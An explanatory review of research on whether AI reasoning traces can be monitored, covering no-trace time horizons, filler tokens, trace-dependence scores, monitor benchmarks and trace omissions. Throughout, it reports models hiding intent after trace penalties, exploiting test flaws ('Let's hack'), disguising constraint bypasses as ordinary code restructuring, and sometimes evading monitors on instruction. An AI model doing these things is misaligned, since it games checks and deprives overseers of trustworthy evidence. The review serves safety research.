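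The premise that the steps pass through the trace depends partly on architecture, since a standard transformer can return a result to its lower layers only by writing it. Truncating or corrupting the trace tests whether a particular model uses what it has written, as Zhu and colleagues showed with an altered carry. But the architecture can change. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which could do more reasoning between written tokens. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

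Paraphrasing a trace tests whether its words keep their ordinary meaning, and the retraining tests on Claude models found no sign of a code in maths traces. Traces can also become harder to follow without any code. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier models and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning, although a reader can generally understand its reasoning.

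All five interventions measure the final answer, so none tests whether the trace contains what the monitor is looking for. A model can write every step that its answer requires without saying why it chose that answer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They think the need for a trace guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears there, and the incriminating part could be missing.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) turns the argument into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would first show that the model can't carry out a dangerous task without a trace, and then that a monitor catches any trace that makes the task possible. The model may leave harmless computation out of the trace or write irrelevant remarks, as long as it can't do the dangerous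 task without writing something the monitor would catch.

Schulz builds on a distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025. In some cases the model needs the trace to reach its answer, and in others the trace may only rationalise an answer the model already has. Emmons and colleagues argued that traces become monitorable when the model needs them. It is therefore important to know what models can do without a reasoning trace.

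### How long a task a model can do without a trace

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this measure to maths problems that models had to answer immediately. To get the human times, he asked Opus 4.5, with reasoning on, how long the median participant in the AIME competition would take on each problem. These times are the model's guesses, though they looked roughly reasonable to him.

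The next step is to fit a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, the curve for the model's success rate has the form

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

which equals one half when t = h. The exponent k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5's no-CoT time horizon was 3.5 minutes and that horizons were doubling every nine months. *Think Fast* (2026) used a broad suite of short tasks and estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* repeats the test with Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute made its own estimate using competition maths.

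| Model | Tasks | Horizon without a trace |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition maths | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | *Think Fast* suite | 3.0 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition maths | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Competition maths | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | *Think Fast* suite, adjusted | 18.7 minutes |

At Greenblatt's rate of doubling, a rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about 28 months. OpenAI released Astra a little over eight months after he published his estimate. The institute warns that Astra's training data may have included some of the maths problems, which would make the model's figure too high.

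The adjusted figure depends on a strong assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks in the suite, and the suite has few long tasks, so the data hardly show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve had a horizon of 150 minutes and an exponent of only 0.28. With that exponent, shortening a task from 150 minutes to one minute raises the success rate only from 50% to 80%. The 95% interval for the horizon began at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper limit.

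To get a usable estimate, the experimenters added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This gave a horizon of 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter on the post objected that Astra might well succeed on about half of real tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the data support only a horizon above 8 minutes. The objection seems right, because the upper end of the interval comes mostly from the assumed failures.

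Horizons also differ greatly between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles and 2.6 hours on a task about detecting sabotage from an agent's actions. Schulz's safety case would need a figure for the particular dangerous task, and an average over puzzles and exam questions is a poor substitute.

### Why tests without a trace should include filler

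Schulz describes two ways to misjudge what a model can do without a trace. A test overestimates this ability if the model can still reason in its visible answer, as happened in many of the comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined. A test underestimates it if the model is denied token positions that it could use for hidden computation. A model usually has such positions in deployment, because any harmless text it writes provides them.

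In the follow-up on Astra, the experimenters tested the effect of filler by adding a line that counted up to some number after each question. They confirmed that the model used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 samples. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, corrected for guessing.

| Counting up to | Competition maths | GPQA Diamond | Strategic scheming, numerical answers |
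|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filler (accuracy) | 77.1% | 89.4% | 92.5% |
| 10 | +2.1 | 0.0 | −14.2 |
| 100 | +9.5 | +3.7 | −10.4 |
| 500 | +12.4 | +3.7 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | +2.7 | −7.5 |

Counting to 500 removed more than half of Astra's errors on competition maths. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* had found that filler and repeated questions each helped Opus 4.5 by only about six points. On the scheming questions, filler lowered Astra's accuracy, and the shortest filler lowered it the most. A lack of computation can't easily explain that pattern, so the filler probably changed how the model approached those questions.

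The relevant figure for a safety case is the model's best score without a reasoning trace, with whatever filler or repetition helps. An evaluator who tested Astra on maths without filler would have underestimated that score by about 12 points.

### Scores for necessity, paraphrase and content

A developer may want to know whether a model depends on its traces, and whether this changes during training. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) proposes three scores for this. For each question, the model writes a trace and an answer, and the experimenter records the probability the model gives to that answer. The experimenter then changes the trace and measures the probability of the same answer again.

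- Necessity compares the model's own trace with no trace.
- Paraphrasability compares it with a reworded trace that has the same meaning and about the same length.
- Substantivity compares it with a trace from an unrelated task, cut or extended to the same number of tokens.

Let p be the probability of the answer after the original trace and q the probability after the change. Necessity and substantivity both equal

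(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

Paraphrasability uses the same formula with the sign of the numerator reversed, so it is negative when rewording makes the answer less likely. All three scores lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with its trace and 0.1 without it. The natural logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303. The numerator is 2.197 and the denominator is 2.408, so necessity is 0.91. Now suppose the probability is 0.8 with an irrelevant trace of the same length. Its logarithm is −0.223, which makes the numerator 0.118 and the denominator 0.329, so substantivity is 0.36.

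In this example, the full trace raises the probability by 80 points, and an irrelevant trace raises it by 70. The content of the trace adds only 10 points, which is reason to suspect that most of the model's computation is hidden. The substantivity score is still clearly positive, so someone who took any positive score as reassuring would miss the problem.

The scores behave this way because they depend on the ratio of the two logarithms. When p is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, so even a small drop produces a large ratio.

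| Probability with the original trace | Probability after the change | Necessity or substantivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the model would give the same answer nine times out of ten without its trace. In the first row, it would nearly always give a different answer, yet its necessity score is lower. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing versions of one model on the same questions than for judging a model by itself. Anyone who publishes the scores should also publish the probabilities.

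### Tests on deliberately altered models

Liu and colleagues checked the scores on versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think that they had trained to reason badly in known ways. They used three tasks: making a string of ones and zeros alternate with the fewest swaps, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, scored between 15% and 18% on these tasks without a reasoning trace and above 90% with one, so the tasks normally require written reasoning. They trained each version of Olmo on 5,000 examples per task.

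| Altered model | What it learned to write | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Correct traces | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Correct traces rewritten with a fixed codebook | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Traces from a different task | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc | Correct traces, with the answer already in the prompt | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |

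The last three columns show what Liu and colleagues expected. They measured how far each altered model moved from the healthy one during training, using the difference in average score relative to the spread. For each of the three faults, the score designed to detect it moved in the expected direction, while the other scores were less regular. The paraphrasability signal was clearest early in training and faded later on the island task, so a developer who tested only the finished model could miss it.

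This validation is easier to pass than it looks. The post-hoc model still had the correct answer in its prompt when the experimenters removed its trace, so it could hardly have had a high necessity score. The internalised model had trained on irrelevant traces, and the substantivity test gave it more of them. The results confirm that the scores respond to these deliberately built-in faults, but they are weaker evidence that the scores would detect a fault that developed in ordinary training.

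Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may do badly after an irrelevant trace because the text is unfamiliar, which would inflate the model's substantivity score. Matched-length filler has the same problem, but here the error is in the more dangerous direction because it can make hidden computation look like reliance on the text.

### How trace length relates to detection

The scores describe how a model uses its trace, but measuring a monitor's performance requires separate tests. OpenAI uses a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In these tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint changed its answer, which theorem it used in a proof, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

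The suite scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the harmless cases.

Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally rises as traces get longer, and OpenAI found the same with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that could read the trace also did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Astra's traces were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths, although the gap narrowed for longer traces. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter traces than Sol, more often wrote almost nothing, and scored lower on nearly every test.

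Longer traces must improve detection through what they contain, or because the model behaves differently at higher effort. OpenAI varied the effort setting, which changes both how much a model writes and what it does. Length alone might improve accuracy, since adding 500 dots to a trace might help the model compute, but the dots would give a monitor no information.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for a monitoring failure. The trace may omit the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. OpenAI's results include all three:

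- Most of the gap between Astra and Sol came from short traces that omitted or weakened the evidence. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.
- On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, where Sol more openly said that it was bypassing a constraint. The monitor missed more of Astra's cases.
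- Some apparent differences came from the monitor and the grader disagreeing about what had happened, for example about which file operation had needed the user's consent.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, but not on tasks that required it to reason in writing.

These findings raise the question of whether training a model to write less makes it harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty could lead a model to skip important steps. However, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that this didn't always happen in tests on open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A shorter trace can leave out repetition and keep the evidence, as Wang and Reid's concise rewrites kept the calculation.

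Developers are hard to compare on any of this. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about five indicators: outside access to traces and architecture, readability, faithfulness, how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the trace adds to monitoring actions alone. None of the three companies reported all five indicators, though every indicator was reported by at least one of them. The companies mostly rely on private tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

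### Why a necessary trace can omit a motive

On one of OpenAI's health tests, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave medical reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. The monitor had trouble detecting the opinion's influence even in long traces. This may be because Astra didn't need the trace for these questions and was justifying an answer it already had.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where that explanation fails. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The experimenters kept only cases where the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a trace, so it could not have settled on the answer before writing.

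They then removed one fact at a time from the prompt. Suppose the model is right in 50 of 100 attempts when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers (20%) must depend on that fact. If only 1 of the 50 traces (2%) uses it, the monitorability score is 2/20, or 0.1. A score below 1 means that the traces use the fact less often than the correct answers must have depended on it.

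In the real data, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either as a reason. Another language model judged whether a trace used a fact or merely repeated it, and agreed with the experimenters' labels about 93% to 95% of the time.

The model could have worked out most of the diagnosis in the trace and taken a fact such as the patient's sex into account only when it answered. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces that the model had written without the fact and found the point where its answer settled. They kept the trace and its internal states fixed, added the fact to the prompt and recomputed the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the fact's influence must therefore have come through the writing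 of the trace, even though the trace didn't mention the fact.

How this happens is still unknown. The fact might make the model slightly more likely to consider one condition before another, or to give one laboratory value more weight. Each sentence would be a real step towards the diagnosis, and the bias would lie in which sentences the model wrote. Corrupting or deleting a step would confirm that the diagnosis depends on the trace but would not reveal the bias.

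Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when a model must spend many consecutive forward passes mainly on what the monitor is looking for. This suggests that the case for monitoring is stronger for complicated sabotage than for favouritism or biased advice. A plan to copy files past a security system has parts that the model must work out and remember, while a preference for one answer can influence a long calculation without ever being a step in it.

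Two other papers support this. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares the same influence delivered explicitly and implicitly. The implicit version still changed the model's behaviour, but the monitor's detection rate was 41 to 46 points lower in two of the four settings and 11 points lower in a third. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark on which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the intermediate reasoning.

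The diagnosis experiments have limits. They cover only harmless influences in models with at most 31 billion parameters, and a patient's sex can be a legitimate medical consideration. The score also doesn't penalise false claims, so a model could get a perfect result by listing every fact as an influence. Even so, these cases show that an influence can be missing from a trace even when the model needs the trace.

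### A trace can reveal a motive without being needed

Conversely, a sentence in a reasoning trace can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't affect what the model does. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and they may have been able to exploit it without writing anything. Deleting such a phrase might not change the model's actions, but it would remove the clearest evidence of what the model was doing.

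A low necessity score therefore doesn't make a trace useless to a monitor. Boppana and colleagues could often decode an answer long before the trace reached it, but a trace written after an early decision can still state the real reason for that decision. The model doesn't have to state it, though, and if a change in training makes it less likely to do so, its accuracy may stay the same while the monitor loses its evidence. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's decline to the model being less likely to put its reasoning into words.

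Measures of how well a trace explains the answer can miss this too. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility and coverage, where coverage means that the trace contains the reasoning someone would need to reach the same output. A trace can give a complete argument for a recommendation but omit that the model would have recommended something else if the user had held a different opinion.

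### Penalties on the written reasoning

Training can make a model's reasoning trace diverge from its behaviour. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an example in 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, penalising "bad thoughts" in the trace during training led models to hide their intent, so the traces looked harmless while the models continued to misbehave.

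A monitor that counted only admitted misbehaviour would record an improvement in such a case. The tests of trace use would probably not detect the change either, because a model can still need its trace to cheat after it has stopped calling it cheating. Truncating the trace could still change the model's answer, and paraphrasing the trace could leave the answer the same. Detecting the change requires an independent record of what the model did.

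Developers can decide not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but that may not be enough to keep the reasoning monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, and their monitorability still fell. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leaks of traces into the grading as one possible cause of such a loss. It identifies another cause in rewards that don't accurately capture what the developer wants.

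Training directly for monitorability can also improve it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports gains both in models whose monitorability had declined and in models where it had not. Nobody yet knows how well those gains hold up under further training, or as models become able to do more without a trace.
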